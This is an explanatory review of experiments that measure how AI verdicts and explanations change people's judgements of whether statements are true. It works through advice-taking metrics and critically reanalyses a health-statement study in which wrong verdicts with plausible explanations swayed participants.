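# How AI verdicts and explanations change people's judgements of whether a statement is true

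## How the experiments work and what they measure

Many people who doubt a claim now ask an AI system instead of a friend, a doctor or a search engine. The system is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to write fluent answers to questions. It can give a verdict on almost any statement within seconds, often with reasons, but some verdicts are wrong, and the wrong ones can be as well written as the right ones. Psychologists and computer scientists therefore run experiments to measure how far an AI's verdict changes a reader's belief in a statement, and whether that belief changes less when the AI is wrong.

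Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that an unreliable system does damage only to the extent that people adopt its conclusions or act on its advice. Ignoring a correct verdict is also harmful, because the reader keeps a false belief that she could have dropped.

### Rate, read, rate again

In the basic procedure, a participant reads a statement, such as "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis", and gives it a veracity rating, a number for how true or false she thinks it is. She then sees a message from an AI, or from what the researchers say is an AI, and rates the statement again. The researchers compare the two ratings. *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) used a typical scale for health statements, from -10 (absolutely sure the statement is incorrect) to 10 (absolutely sure it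 is correct), with zero for no opinion.

Researchers often write the AI's messages themselves or generate them in advance, so that they can choose which statements get a wrong verdict and what sort of reason goes with it. This is less realistic than using live output, but it lets them show one group only a verdict ("true" or "false") and another group the same verdict with an explanation, so any difference between the groups comes from the explanation. A live chatbot would tend to get the obscure statements wrong, and researchers could not separate the effect of the error from the effect of the obscurity.

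A between-group variant drops the first rating. One group reads the statements with the AI's message beside them, another reads the same statements without it, and each person rates each statement once. If the researchers assign people to the groups at random, the difference between the two average ratings estimates the effect of the message. With no earlier ratings to compare, they can't tell whose ratings changed or who switched between judging a statement true and judging it false.

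Some studies use both arrangements. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which laypeople predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. Some participants saw a statistical model's prediction before making their own, while others made their own first and could revise it after seeing the model's.

Asking people to rate a statement before they see the AI's verdict probably affects the result. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) had people estimate the calories in foods with the help of other people's guesses, and those who could not form their own estimate beforehand did better than those who could. Their explanation is that people give too much weight to an opinion they already hold. If this carries over to true-or-false statements, an experiment that asks for a first rating will tend to find less influence than the same message would have on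 someone who had never thought about the question. This is a reason to be careful when comparing results from the two designs.

### What advice research had already found

Before chatbots existed, psychologists developed this procedure to study how people use advice from one another. They call it the judge-adviser system. The judge has to make a decision, and the adviser gives an opinion that the judge may use or ignore. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, credit the design to a 1995 paper by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*, reviewed the research for people who study organisations. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, covered 143 studies from 2006 to 2020.

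Most of the laboratory work uses quantities, which makes the adviser's influence easy to compute. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of fifteen historical events, among them the opening of the Suez Canal. In a second round each student saw the question again with two numbers: her own earlier estimate, and one that the computer had drawn from a pool of 50 estimates by other students. She then gave a final answer. Yaniv summarised each answer as a weight of advice:

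weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In Yaniv's sample question, the student's first estimate is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830. If the student's final answer were 1885, she would have moved 20 of the possible 75 years toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.27. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The formula makes sense only when the final answer lies between the two estimates, as it did in over 95% of Yaniv's cases.

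The mean weight across his students was also 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already named this habit of giving advice less weight than one's own estimate "egocentric discounting". It makes judgements less accurate when judge and adviser are about equally well informed, because averaging their estimates partly cancels their errors. The best weight in that case is generally 0.5. Logg and colleagues put the usual weight in research on human advice at 30 to 35%.

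Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own estimates but see only the adviser's conclusion, so their own view looks better supported. People who know more about the subject can think of more support for their view, and in his data the more knowledgeable students did discount advice more. If he is right, advice from a person or an AI should have more influence when it comes with reasons than when it is only a number or a verdict, though the reasons would not necessarily have to be good.

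This literature's advice to split the difference does not transfer to AI. It is sensible for two students of similar ability, but an AI may be far more accurate than its reader on one topic and less accurate on another. No fixed weight on the AI's judgement is therefore right, and a low weight is not in itself a mistake.

Other experiments test whether people treat a machine's advice as they treat a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people watch a statistical algorithm make forecasts and then choose between it and a human forecaster. People often chose the human, even when they had seen the algorithm do better, because they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

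Logg and colleagues found the reverse, which they named algorithm appreciation. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the same advice, "163 pounds", and guessed again. Some believed the advice came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from earlier participants. The weight of advice was 0.45 in the first group and 0.30 in the second. The preference for the algorithm was weaker when people had to choose between its estimate and their own, and among professional forecasters.

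The two results are more compatible than their names suggest. As Logg and colleagues note, people in the control conditions of the 2015 study chose the algorithm more often than they chose a human, and later writers have cited the paper as evidence of a general distrust that it never claimed to show. Watching the algorithm err makes people avoid it. In many experiments on AI verdicts, researchers don't tell participants the correct answers during the task, so participants have little chance to see the AI err, and appreciation is the better guess about their initial attitude. Yaniv and Kleinberger found a related asymmetry with human advisers, who seem to lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

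### From two ratings to a measure

A verdict of TRUE or FALSE is not a quantity like 1830, and researchers have several ways of turning two veracity ratings into a result. Write x for a person's first rating and y for her second, and let v be +1 when the AI's verdict is TRUE and −1 when it is FALSE. Her signed shift is then

signed shift = v × (y − x)

which is positive if she went the AI's way, negative if she went the other way and zero if she stayed where she was.

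Movement toward the AI is the share of people whose signed shift is above zero. It doesn't measure how far each person moved, so a change from 8 to 7 counts as much as a change from 8 to −10.

The mean signed shift is the average of the individual shifts, including zeros and negatives. It doesn't show how many people moved. An average of 4 points could mean that everyone moved 4 points, or that a fifth of the group moved 20 and the rest didn't move. The second case is plausible because Sergeeva and colleagues mention evidence from advice research that people tend either to keep their own answer or to adopt the adviser's outright. The size of a shift also depends on the scale. Jones and colleagues score confidence from −100 (certain of the opposite answer) to +100 (certain of the adviser's answer), then halve the change so that the largest possible shift is 100. A 30-point shift on their measure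 therefore covers 30% of the scale, which would be 6 points on a scale from −10 to 10.

A polarity flip is a change of side between two ratings. The strict count includes only people who gave one rating above zero and the other below. The inclusive count, which Sergeeva and colleagues use, adds people who began at exactly zero and then took a side. The choice of count matters most for unfamiliar statements, where many people start with no opinion. A person who falls from 6 to 0 has given up her belief but has not changed sides, so neither count includes her. Researchers have no natural rule for the midpoint. In a set of judgements about deepfake videos, Berger and colleagues assigned each midpoint answer to a side at random.

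Flips also depend heavily on where people begin. A two-point drop turns a 1 into a −1, while a five-point drop turns an 8 into a 3, which is still on the "true" side. So even if the AI's message moves everybody by the same amount, it will produce more flips on a statement people are lukewarm about than on one they firmly believe.

### Five people and one verdict

Suppose that the AI's verdict on a statement is FALSE, and that five people rate the statement before and after they see it.

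| Person | First rating | Second rating | Shift toward the AI | Flip, strict count | Flip, inclusive count | Weight of advice if FALSE means −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5 | no | no | 0.28 |
| B | 2 | −4 | 6 | yes | yes | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | −5 | 5 | no | yes | 0.50 |
| D | −3 | −7 | 4 | no | no | 0.57 |
| E | 6 | 6 | 0 | no | no | 0 |

Four of the five people moved toward the AI's verdict (80%). Two flipped on the inclusive count (40%) and one on the strict count (20%). The mean signed shift is (5 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 0) / 5 = 4 points, a fifth of the scale. The number of people who rated the statement true fell from three to two.

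All of these figures come from the same ten ratings, so a writer could choose a dramatic one or a reassuring one. The group's average moves from 2.6 to −1.4, which is now on the "false" side of the scale, although only one person went from believing the statement to disbelieving it. "Movement toward the AI" also includes Person D, who already thought the statement false and whom the AI only made surer. That benefits her if the verdict is right, but makes her harder to correct if it is wrong.

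The average in the last column depends on an assumption that the other columns don't need. To divide by "advice minus first rating", a researcher has to decide where on the scale the advice lies, and the word FALSE has no set position. If the researcher puts it at −10, the five weights average 0.37. If the researcher puts it at −5, because a reader might take FALSE to mean "probably false", person A's weight becomes 5/13, or 0.38, B's becomes 0.86 and C's becomes 1. Person D, who went from −3 to −7, has now moved past the advice and gets a weight of 2. The average is then 0.85, or 0.65 if the researcher caps D's weight at 1. Logg and colleagues follow the usual practice of changing weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1.

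A value of −10 is not obviously right either, because the bare verdict in the health-statement study told people only that a statement was "likely" to be true or false, which is less than certain. Weight of advice is more reliable when the AI gives a number. In the deepfake study that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, participants marked their judgement on a slider and then saw the AI's own probability, so the position of the advice was known. For plain verdicts, the mean signed shift is the safer measure because it doesn't require assigning the verdict a position on the scale.

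### Switching, and whether the AI was right

Some experiments use questions with two possible answers, A or B, and ask for a confidence rating as well. The natural measure there is the switch rate: of the people whose first answer differed from the AI's, the share who then adopted the AI's answer. A raw switch rate overstates the AI's influence, because people who were guessing the first time might well have guessed differently the second time with no advice at all. Jones and colleagues, who studied whether people stop following an AI with a bad track record, therefore compare it with a chance baseline:

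chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

where c is the person's confidence in her first answer, from 0 to 1. Someone who is certain never switches by chance, and someone who has no idea switches half the time. One way to arrive at the formula is to suppose that a person knows her answer with probability c and otherwise tosses a coin each time she is asked. At 20% confidence the baseline is 40%, so a switch rate of 50% in a group that unsure would be only ten points above chance.

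The baseline, which is how often people would change their answers without advice, is estimated from a model rather than observed. It is probably too high for unsure people, because the model assumes they answer at random the second time, when they may remember their first guess and repeat it to be consistent. People who report complete confidence do sometimes change their minds, so the baseline could be too low for them. Observing a group that answers twice without advice would show how often people actually change their answers.

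None of the measures so far takes account of whether the AI was right. A mean shift of 4 points toward a correct verdict is good news, and the same shift toward a wrong one is not. Discernment brings the truth in:

discernment = mean rating of true statements − mean rating of false statements

If people rate true statements at 4 on average and false ones at 1, their discernment is the difference, 3. An AI that calls everything false and lowers every rating by 4 points changes the averages to 0 and −3 but leaves discernment at 3. Starting from the same averages, an AI that raises ratings of true statements by 2 points and lowers ratings of false ones by 2 moves people half as far but increases discernment to 7. A study that reports only movement or only discernment therefore misses part of the AI's effect. Discernment suits the between-group design well because it needs only one rating per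 statement.

Overreliance and underreliance sort the cases by the AI's correctness. Overreliance is accepting the AI's verdict when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. As rates:

overreliance = wrong verdicts accepted / wrong verdicts seen

underreliance = right verdicts rejected / right verdicts seen

The measured rate of overreliance depends on which cases are counted. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions about matters such as skin lesions, hotel reviews and news headlines, and looked at the cases in which the person's own answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time, so underreliance was 66%. When it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, so overreliance was 20%. But the AI was wrong in about 23% of all cases, and people's own answers differed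 from the AI's in only 13% of all cases. In the remaining 10%, they had made the same mistake by themselves. If those agreements are counted as acceptance, overreliance rises to roughly half. The lower figure isolates the influence of the advice, while the higher one is closer to how often people end up with the wrong answer when the AI's verdict is wrong.

A low overreliance rate may also come from plain stubbornness. Somebody who never takes advice has no overreliance whatever. To separate good judgement about advice from a general willingness to take it, Berger and colleagues borrow signal detection theory, a method for describing how well an observer tells a signal from noise. The hit rate is how often people follow correct advice that opposes them, and the false-alarm rate is how often they follow wrong advice. If z turns a proportion into its position on the standard normal curve, then

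discrimination = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad scores zero on discrimination, and a positive bias means a general reluctance to take advice. The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a discrimination of about 0.43 and a bias of about 0.63, so people were only slightly able to tell good AI advice from bad, and they turned most of it down. Consistent with this, people with AI advice were about 5.5 percentage points more accurate than people who decided alone when the AI was right, and about 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. The advice helped overall because the AI was right more than three times out of four.

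In most of these studies, the AI gave a classification or a probability. A conversational system that argues for its answer may well influence people more. The studies still show that people don't simply defer to the AI.

### What the statistical tests can establish

The simplest test for a before-and-after design is the paired t-test. It divides the average of people's changes by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the changes divided by the square root of the number of people. For the five people above, the mean change is 4 and the standard error is about 1.05, so t is about 3.8 and the p-value is just under 0.02. This means that if the true average change were zero, a result at least this large would occur less than one time in fifty. If instead one person had moved 20 points and the other four had not moved, the mean change would still be 4, but t would be only 1, which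 is too small to establish a change.

The test detects changes that are consistent across people, but it doesn't show what caused them. A significant result means that second ratings differ from first ratings on average, and a persuasive AI is only one of several possible reasons. With a few hundred participants, even a trivial change can reach significance, so the size of the shift matters more than the p-value.

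Logistic regression models a different outcome, whether or not a person moved. When staying, moving toward the AI and moving away are separate outcomes, researchers use a multinomial version. They use logistic regression to test whether one kind of message moves more people than another while holding age or education constant. It usually reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Suppose that 60% of readers move after a bare verdict and 80% after an explanation. The odds of moving are 60 to 40, or 1.5, in the first group and 80 to 20, or 4, in the second. The odds ratio is about 2.7, but the share of people who moved is only a third higher in the second group. If both groups saw the AI's verdict, the comparison measures only what the explanation added, not the effect of the verdict itself.

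Mixed models address another problem, which is that the ratings are not all independent. If a hundred people each rate ten statements, the study has a thousand pairs of ratings but far fewer independent observations, because some people shift readily on everything and some statements are easy to doubt. An analysis that ignores this will understate the uncertainty in its results. A mixed model gives each person, each statement, or both their own adjustment, and treats these adjustments as draws from a wider population of people or statements. Adjustments for statements let researchers generalise beyond the ten tested to other statements of the same kind.

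How well the results generalize to other statements depends on which differences between statements the statistical model includes. If it has only a separate intercept for each statement, the average change in people's judgements can vary between statements, but the difference between, say, true and false verdicts is the same for all of them. Letting that difference vary too is more cautious but needs more data. Small samples can't always support even the simpler model. Jones and colleagues had to drop the adjustment for questions from two of their analyses, one with 40 trials and the other with 24, because they could not estimate it reliably from the data. No model can make up for testing only ten statements, or make those statements typical if the researchers picked them because they were surprising.

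### Four threats to inference

The health-statement study has no group that rates twice without advice, so it can't separate the AI's influence from other reasons people change their answers, such as thinking a little longer or placing the slider less carefully the second time. If the AI had no influence, and on the second rating 20% of people repeated their number, 40% went up and 40% went down, then 40% would still count as having "moved toward the AI". The same problem affects any study in which every participant sees a verdict.

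Because ratings can change at random even without advice, some experiments include a control group that rates each statement twice and sees nothing in between. The effect of the AI is the mean change in the group with advice minus the mean change in the control group. Without a control group, researchers can count the people whose ratings moved away from the AI's verdict, since random changes would move about as many people away from it as toward it. They can also show TRUE to a random half of the participants and FALSE to the other half for the same statement. Random changes can't explain a difference between the halves, but this comparison measures only the gap between the effects of the two verdicts, not the effect of either one alone.

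**Regression to the mean.** A single rating reflects partly a person's settled opinion and partly chance. Chance has usually pushed extreme answers further in the direction they lean, so people who give them tend to answer somewhat closer to the middle the next time. These shifts cancel out across a whole sample, but not when researchers select people or questions for their extreme first answers. If they looked only at A, B and E from the example above, who first rated the statement true, those ratings would probably fall somewhat with or without an AI. Because the AI's verdict is FALSE, the fall would look like persuasion.

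Jones and colleagues chose for each participant some questions that she had answered very confidently and one about which she was especially unsure. After the conversations, mean confidence had fallen from 91% to 86% on the confident questions and risen from 21% to 76% on the unsure ones. Regression to the mean would move both numbers in these directions. It seems unlikely to explain the whole 55-point rise, but its share is unknown because the experiments had no group that answered the same selected questions twice without a conversation in between.

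Asking people the same question before and after a message hints that the message should affect their answer. Some participants will move the slider a little because they think the researchers want them to, without believing anything new. What the researchers tell them can strengthen or weaken the hint. Sergeeva and colleagues told participants that they were helping to test an AI assistant for checking health misinformation, which suggests that the assistant is worth listening to. Jones and colleagues warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically.

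Rewarding accuracy partly addresses this problem, because participants who change their answers out of politeness may lose the reward. Yaniv paid a bonus for each final estimate that was better than average, and Logg and colleagues entered accurate guessers in a raffle. Sergeeva and colleagues list the lack of such an incentive as a limitation of their study. The between-group design also helps, because a person who rates only once has no earlier answer to revise to please the experimenter. However, participants can still see that the AI's message is there for a reason.

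On a scale from −10 (FALSE) to 10 (TRUE), a person's starting rating limits how far they can move in each direction. Someone who rates a statement at 8 can move 18 points toward FALSE but only 2 toward TRUE. Someone already at −10 who reads the verdict FALSE can't move any closer to it, so they count as unmoved even though they fully agree with it.

This can distort the comparison that matters most, between right and wrong verdicts. Suppose that people rate a set of true statements at 5 on average, and that any verdict moves their ratings 30% of the way to the end of the scale it favours. The correct verdict, TRUE, then raises the average by 1.5 points, while the wrong verdict, FALSE, lowers it by 4.5. Readers of the raw shifts would conclude that wrong verdicts are three times as persuasive as correct ones, even though both move ratings by the same proportion of the available distance.

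Dividing each shift by the available distance removes that illusion, but it brings back the assumption that TRUE means 10 and FALSE means −10. Yaniv also found that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own opinion, so even a reader who treats both verdicts fairly may shift by different percentages. A better check is to compare people who started the same distance from the verdict they saw, such as those at 3 who read FALSE and those at −3 who read TRUE. This requires a large sample because each comparison excludes most participants.

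## Health statements rated before and after an AI verdict

Sergeeva and colleagues published an experiment in 2023 that compared the effect of an AI verdict alone on health statements with that of the same verdict plus a good or bad reason. They mainly conclude that getting advice from an AI matters more than the quality of the reason attached to it. Their tables support part of this, but also show that a good reason matters more than the conclusion suggests.

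### The statements and the messages

The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw ten statements in random order and rated each one on the scale from −10 to 10 before and after reading the AI's message. The statements came from the health questions in TruthfulQA, a collection for testing whether language models answer truthfully. Most are popular false beliefs, such as the idea that brown sugar is healthier than white.

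The AI's verdict was wrong on five statements and right on the other five. Every participant saw the same verdicts, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups, which differed only in the reasons given for those verdicts. The reported percentages fit groups of 100, 103 and 97 people.

One group saw a nearly bare verdict: "Based on the data collected by the system, it is likely to be TRUE" (or FALSE). Its only support was the mention of data, which the reader might assume to be good.

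Another group saw the verdict with an implausible explanation, meant to imitate the output of a small or badly trained model. These explanations were off topic, deliberately vague or better suited to the opposite verdict. The remaining group saw a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for arguments on both sides of each statement and showed participants only the side that matched the verdict.

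For the false statement that a shower will sober you up, which the AI called TRUE, the plausible explanation was that alcohol dehydrates people and a shower hydrates the skin, especially if you also drink some water in the shower. The implausible explanation was about soda, which supposedly slows the absorption of alcohol. For the claim that pink Himalayan salt is healthier than table salt, which the AI correctly called FALSE, the plausible explanation was that the salt contains too few extra minerals to matter. The implausible one began with the statement that the search results mentioned no benefits for cats.

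### How many people moved

The table gives the percentage of each group who moved toward the AI's verdict and the percentage who flipped, for bare verdicts, implausible explanations and plausible explanations in that order. The AI was wrong about the first five statements.

| Statement | AI's verdict | Moved toward the AI (bare / implausible / plausible) | Flipped (bare / implausible / plausible) |
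|---|---|---|---|
| A shower sobers you up | TRUE (wrong) | 53 / 41 / 73 | 28 / 18 / 36 |
| Coughing can stop a heart attack | TRUE (wrong) | 66 / 79 / 89 | 31 / 43 / 57 |
| Washing packaged chicken raises the risk of food poisoning | FALSE (wrong) | 43 / 47 / 53 | 23 / 16 / 25 |
| Women who live together have synchronised cycles | TRUE (wrong) | 54 / 58 / 64 | 12 / 16 / 18 |
| Type 1 diabetes is caused by food | TRUE (wrong) | 58 / 69 / 81 | 35 / 33 / 49 |
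| A heart attack is the same as a cardiac arrest | FALSE (right) | 65 / 71 / 78 | 31 / 34 / 48 |
| Pink Himalayan salt is healthier than table salt | FALSE (right) | 63 / 63 / 65 | 23 / 32 / 45 |
| Diabetics can safely eat sweets in moderation | TRUE (right) | 56 / 52 / 67 | 12 / 10 / 21 |
| Low-fat foods are always healthier | FALSE (right) | 50 / 61 / 49 | 21 / 17 / 15 |
| Brown sugar is healthier than white | FALSE (right) | 67 / 56 / 69 | 27 / 31 / 38 |
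| **Average** | | **57.5 / 59.6 / 68.8** | **24.3 / 24.9 / 35.2** |

A verdict without an explanation changed the ratings of over half of the readers on average, and about a quarter of them changed sides on whether the statement was true. Adding a plausible explanation raised both figures by about eleven percentage points, while an implausible one made almost no difference. Sergeeva and colleagues write that between 9 and 50% of participants flipped, depending on the statement and the message, but their table gives a maximum of 56.7%, for the coughing statement with a plausible explanation.

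The study had no control group, so some of this movement may be accidental. A later experiment by Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, gives an idea of how much. In it, 304 people rated general factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's answer. Ratings moved toward the AI's position in 58.7% of cases, stayed the same in 22.1% and moved away in 19.3%. Some of the movement away came from participants misreading the AI's position, which happened about one time in ten. When the researchers instead used the position participants thought the AI had taken, the share moving away fell to 12.2%.

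If accidental changes go in both directions equally often, subtracting 12 to 19 points from the 57.5% for bare verdicts leaves roughly 38 to 45% of readers who changed their rating because of the verdict. This estimate is rough because the rate of accidental changes comes from a different experiment with different statements. The estimate could be too low, because Wu and colleagues kept each person's first rating visible on the scale, which should make accidental changes rarer.

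The missing control group is less of a problem for the average change in ratings, because random changes in individual ratings largely cancel out. The average rating rose for all five statements that the AI called TRUE and fell for all five that it called FALSE. The researchers ran a paired t-test for each statement and each kind of message, thirty in all, and every one was significant after correction for multiple testing. The averages are unlikely to have moved toward the verdict all thirty times if the verdicts had no influence, though some participants may have been going along with what they thought the researchers wanted.

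Flips are harder to interpret because Sergeeva and colleagues include people who began at zero, with no opinion, and don't report how many there were. The share who went from believing a statement to disbelieving it, or the reverse, could therefore be well below the 24.3% for bare verdicts. The difference matters to a public-health official because someone who knew that cohabiting women's cycles don't synchronise and now thinks they do has lost a correct belief, while someone who had never thought about it has only acquired a new one.

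The flip percentages also use the whole group as the denominator, including people who already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change sides. This probably explains the low figures for synchronised cycles, where a small majority already held the mistaken belief that the AI endorsed. Most people initially doubted that coughing stops a heart attack, so many more of them could flip.

Wu and colleagues did not let participants choose the midpoint of the scale, so everyone had to lean one way and every flip was a strict one. Participants flipped toward the AI in 21% of responses. That is not far below the inclusive figure for health verdicts given without a reason, although the AI in this study always gave one.

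### Bad reasons compared with no reasons

On average, people who read an implausible explanation changed their ratings about as often as people who read only the verdict. Sergeeva and colleagues summarise this by saying that bad explanations are "as good as" no explanations. This is surprising if you expect a silly reason to make a verdict less credible.

Comparing the sizes of the shifts gives the same result. Adding an implausible explanation increased the average shift toward the AI on five statements and reduced it on the other five, with a net effect across all ten of less than a tenth of a point. None of the ten differences was statistically significant. But the study was too small to show that the two kinds of message were equivalent for any one statement. On the shower statement, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the implausible explanation runs from a loss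 of 2.2 points to a gain of 0.7. The bare verdict had moved people by only 2.7 points, so a true loss of two points would mean that the soda explanation had removed most of the verdict's influence.

The average also combines "implausible" explanations of varying quality, some of which were not obviously bad. The one for type 1 diabetes described a new study, presented at a scientific meeting of the American Diabetes Association, in which one or two sugary drinks a day raised children's risk of the disease. A reader without medical training would have little reason to find this worse than the "plausible" explanation for the same statement, that carbohydrates strain the pancreas. The implausible explanation for coughing also cited recent research in favour of it. The one for heart attack and cardiac arrest repeated that the two were not the same and advised calling an ambulance, which is uninformative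 but agrees with the verdict.

On those three statements, the implausible explanations moved 73% of people on average, compared with 63% for the bare verdicts. Four other explanations were plainly off topic or at odds with the verdict. The explanation for the shower statement was about soda, the one for Himalayan salt was about cats, and the one for diabetics' sweets was about cucumber. The fourth said that brown sugar may contain slightly more nutrients, although the verdict was that it is not healthier. On these four statements, the implausible explanations moved 53% of people, compared with 60% for the bare verdicts.

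This grouping is only suggestive, because it was based on the explanations after the results were known and covers only seven of the ten statements. It does fit a simpler account, in which readers gave a verdict somewhat more weight when the reason sounded relevant and somewhat less when it didn't. On this account, the effects cancelled out because the researchers had put both kinds of reason in the same group. Part of the original finding still holds, since even the plainly bad reasons left most of the verdict's influence intact. More than half of the readers still moved toward a verdict supported by a remark about cats or cucumbers.

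Bad explanations had a larger negative effect in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which reports an experiment where 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of an AI called Theta. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether these were right or wrong. But when an explanation for a wrong answer contained inconsistencies, people relied on that answer less than when they saw no explanation. The effect may be larger because a contradiction is a stronger warning than an irrelevant remark. A reader who finds a sentence about cats may think the program attached the wrong text to a verdict it reached in some other way, but two claims that can't both be true make the answer itself look unreliable.

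Sergeeva and colleagues offer further evidence that bad advice sways people. In comments after the experiment, 42% of the people in the implausible group brought up the quality of the advice, yet between 40 and 78% of the group had moved toward it, depending on the statement. The people who complained may have been the ones who didn't move, so these percentages don't necessarily mean that people recognised bad advice and followed it anyway. The researchers could have checked this by comparing the shifts of people who complained with those of people who didn't, but they don't report this comparison.

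### What a good reason adds

Verdicts with plausible explanations clearly influenced people more than bare verdicts, but how much more depends on the measure. The verdict accounts for most of the effect on how many people changed their ratings. After a bare verdict, 57.5% did so, and a plausible explanation raised that share by 11 percentage points. Sergeeva and colleagues conclude that the effect of the explanation's quality is "much smaller" than the effect of getting any advice.

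The sizes of the shifts give a different impression. The researchers' linear regression estimates the average change after a bare verdict and how much each kind of explanation added to it. The table below reverses the signs for statements that the AI called FALSE, so positive numbers always mean movement toward the AI's verdict.

| Statement | Shift after a bare verdict | Added by an implausible explanation | Added by a plausible explanation |
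|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 2.7 | −0.7 | 2.8 |
| Coughing | 3.2 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Chicken | 2.4 | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| Synchronised cycles | 2.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Type 1 diabetes | 3.7 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Heart attack | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Himalayan salt | 2.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Diabetics and sweets | 1.9 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| Low-fat foods | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Brown sugar | 2.8 | −1.0 | 1.6 |
| **Average** | **2.7** | **0.1** | **2.0** |

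On the shower and coughing statements, the plausible explanation changed ratings more than the verdict alone had. On the type 1 diabetes and heart attack statements, it changed them nearly as much. Over all ten statements, the verdict shifted ratings by 2.7 points and the explanation by another 2.0. The verdict's effect was bigger on eight of the ten statements ("often bigger", in the abstract's words), but much bigger on only a few.

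The two measures give different results because an explanation can make people change their ratings by more without making more people change them. Himalayan salt is the clearest case. 63% of readers changed their rating after the bare verdict and 65% after the plausible explanation, but the average shift rose from 2.9 points to 4.8, and the share who flipped rose from 23% to 45%.

The explanation's effect was not statistically significant for four statements: chicken, synchronised cycles, diabetics' sweets and low-fat foods. With about a hundred people per group, the confidence intervals extend roughly a point and a half in either direction, so the study could easily have missed an effect of one point. The possible reasons some explanations added so little are guesses. The chicken explanation was confusing because it began with "Yes" although the verdict was FALSE. The claim about low-fat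 foods contains the word "always", so many people may have doubted it from the beginning, leaving less room for their ratings to change.

The paper also has a misprint in its logistic regression, which tests whether more people moved their ratings. For the statement about coughing with a plausible explanation, the coefficient is 1.81, which lies outside the printed confidence interval of 0.02 to 1.39. The interval and p-value are identical to those for the implausible explanation of the same statement, which suggests that somebody copied them into the wrong cell. The mistake probably doesn't affect the conclusion, because the odds ratio of 6.08 matches the coefficient and the linear regression also found a large effect for this statement.

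Plausible explanations also increased the influence of wrong verdicts at least as much as that of right ones. With them, the share who moved rose from 55% to 72% on the five statements where the AI was wrong, and from 60% to 66% where it was right. This does not show that falsehoods are easier to defend, because the two sets contained different statements and mostly opposite verdicts. Four of the five wrong verdicts were TRUE, while four of the five right ones were FALSE, and people may find it easier to accept a reason for believing something than a reason for doubting it. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to vary the verdict on the same statement or use many more statements, as later work on news headlines does.

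Wu and colleagues found that longer answers with more facts, statistics and sources were more persuasive than short ones with a single fact and a single source. The added detail increased the shift by 3.7 points on their 100-point scale and made a flip more likely. The plausible health explanations added the equivalent of almost 10 points, but they were compared with a verdict alone, whereas even the short answers in the later study included a fact. The first relevant reason probably has a larger effect than any that follow.

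### When the majority was right

Sergeeva and colleagues compared which side of the scale each group favoured before and after the five wrong verdicts, to see whether the public as a whole kept its correct beliefs. At the start, most people were right about showers, coughing and type 1 diabetes, but a narrow majority was wrong about chicken and synchronised cycles.

After a bare verdict, all three groups kept their correct majorities. After an implausible explanation, two groups kept theirs and one lost it. That group was rating the statement on type 1 diabetes, for which the "implausible" reason was the supposed study from the medical conference. After a plausible explanation, the majority in all three groups was wrong.

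When the AI's verdict was wrong, adding a plausible explanation of a few fluent sentences overturned the public consensus in every case where it had been correct, leaving the group believing something false. No other type of advice did this every time. The bare verdict, which was the simplest advice, never did, though it made people less sure of what they knew. In their discussion, the researchers mistakenly credit "relatively simple, non-detailed advice" with overturning the correct consensus in every case. The mistake matters because the result it misdescribes is the best argument in the paper against its own main conclusion.

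This result is limited evidence because it rests on only three statements, and whether a group crosses the middle of the scale depends on how close to the middle it began. The researchers also use "majority opinion" and "averaged assessment" for the same result, although an average can cross zero without most people changing their ratings. They report the majorities only for statements that received wrong verdicts, so their analysis can show harm but not benefit. Correct verdicts may well have changed the majority's view from wrong to right on other statements.

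### Why people's trust in the AI says little about their shifts

After the ten statements, participants rated how far they agreed that they had trusted the assistant's information and data. People who reported more trust tended to move further toward the AI's verdicts, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between trust and shift toward the AI averaged about 0.30 across the ten statements for bare verdicts, 0.27 for implausible explanations and 0.16 for plausible ones. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that trust and shift have in common, which was around 9% for bare verdicts and less than 3% for plausible explanations.

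Sergeeva and colleagues suggest that people rely on their general opinion of the system when they have no better basis for judgement, but judge the reason itself when they are given a plausible one. Someone who distrusts the system can therefore still find its explanation convincing. This account is sensible, and if it is right, making users more sceptical of AI in general will not protect them much against well-written but mistaken explanations.

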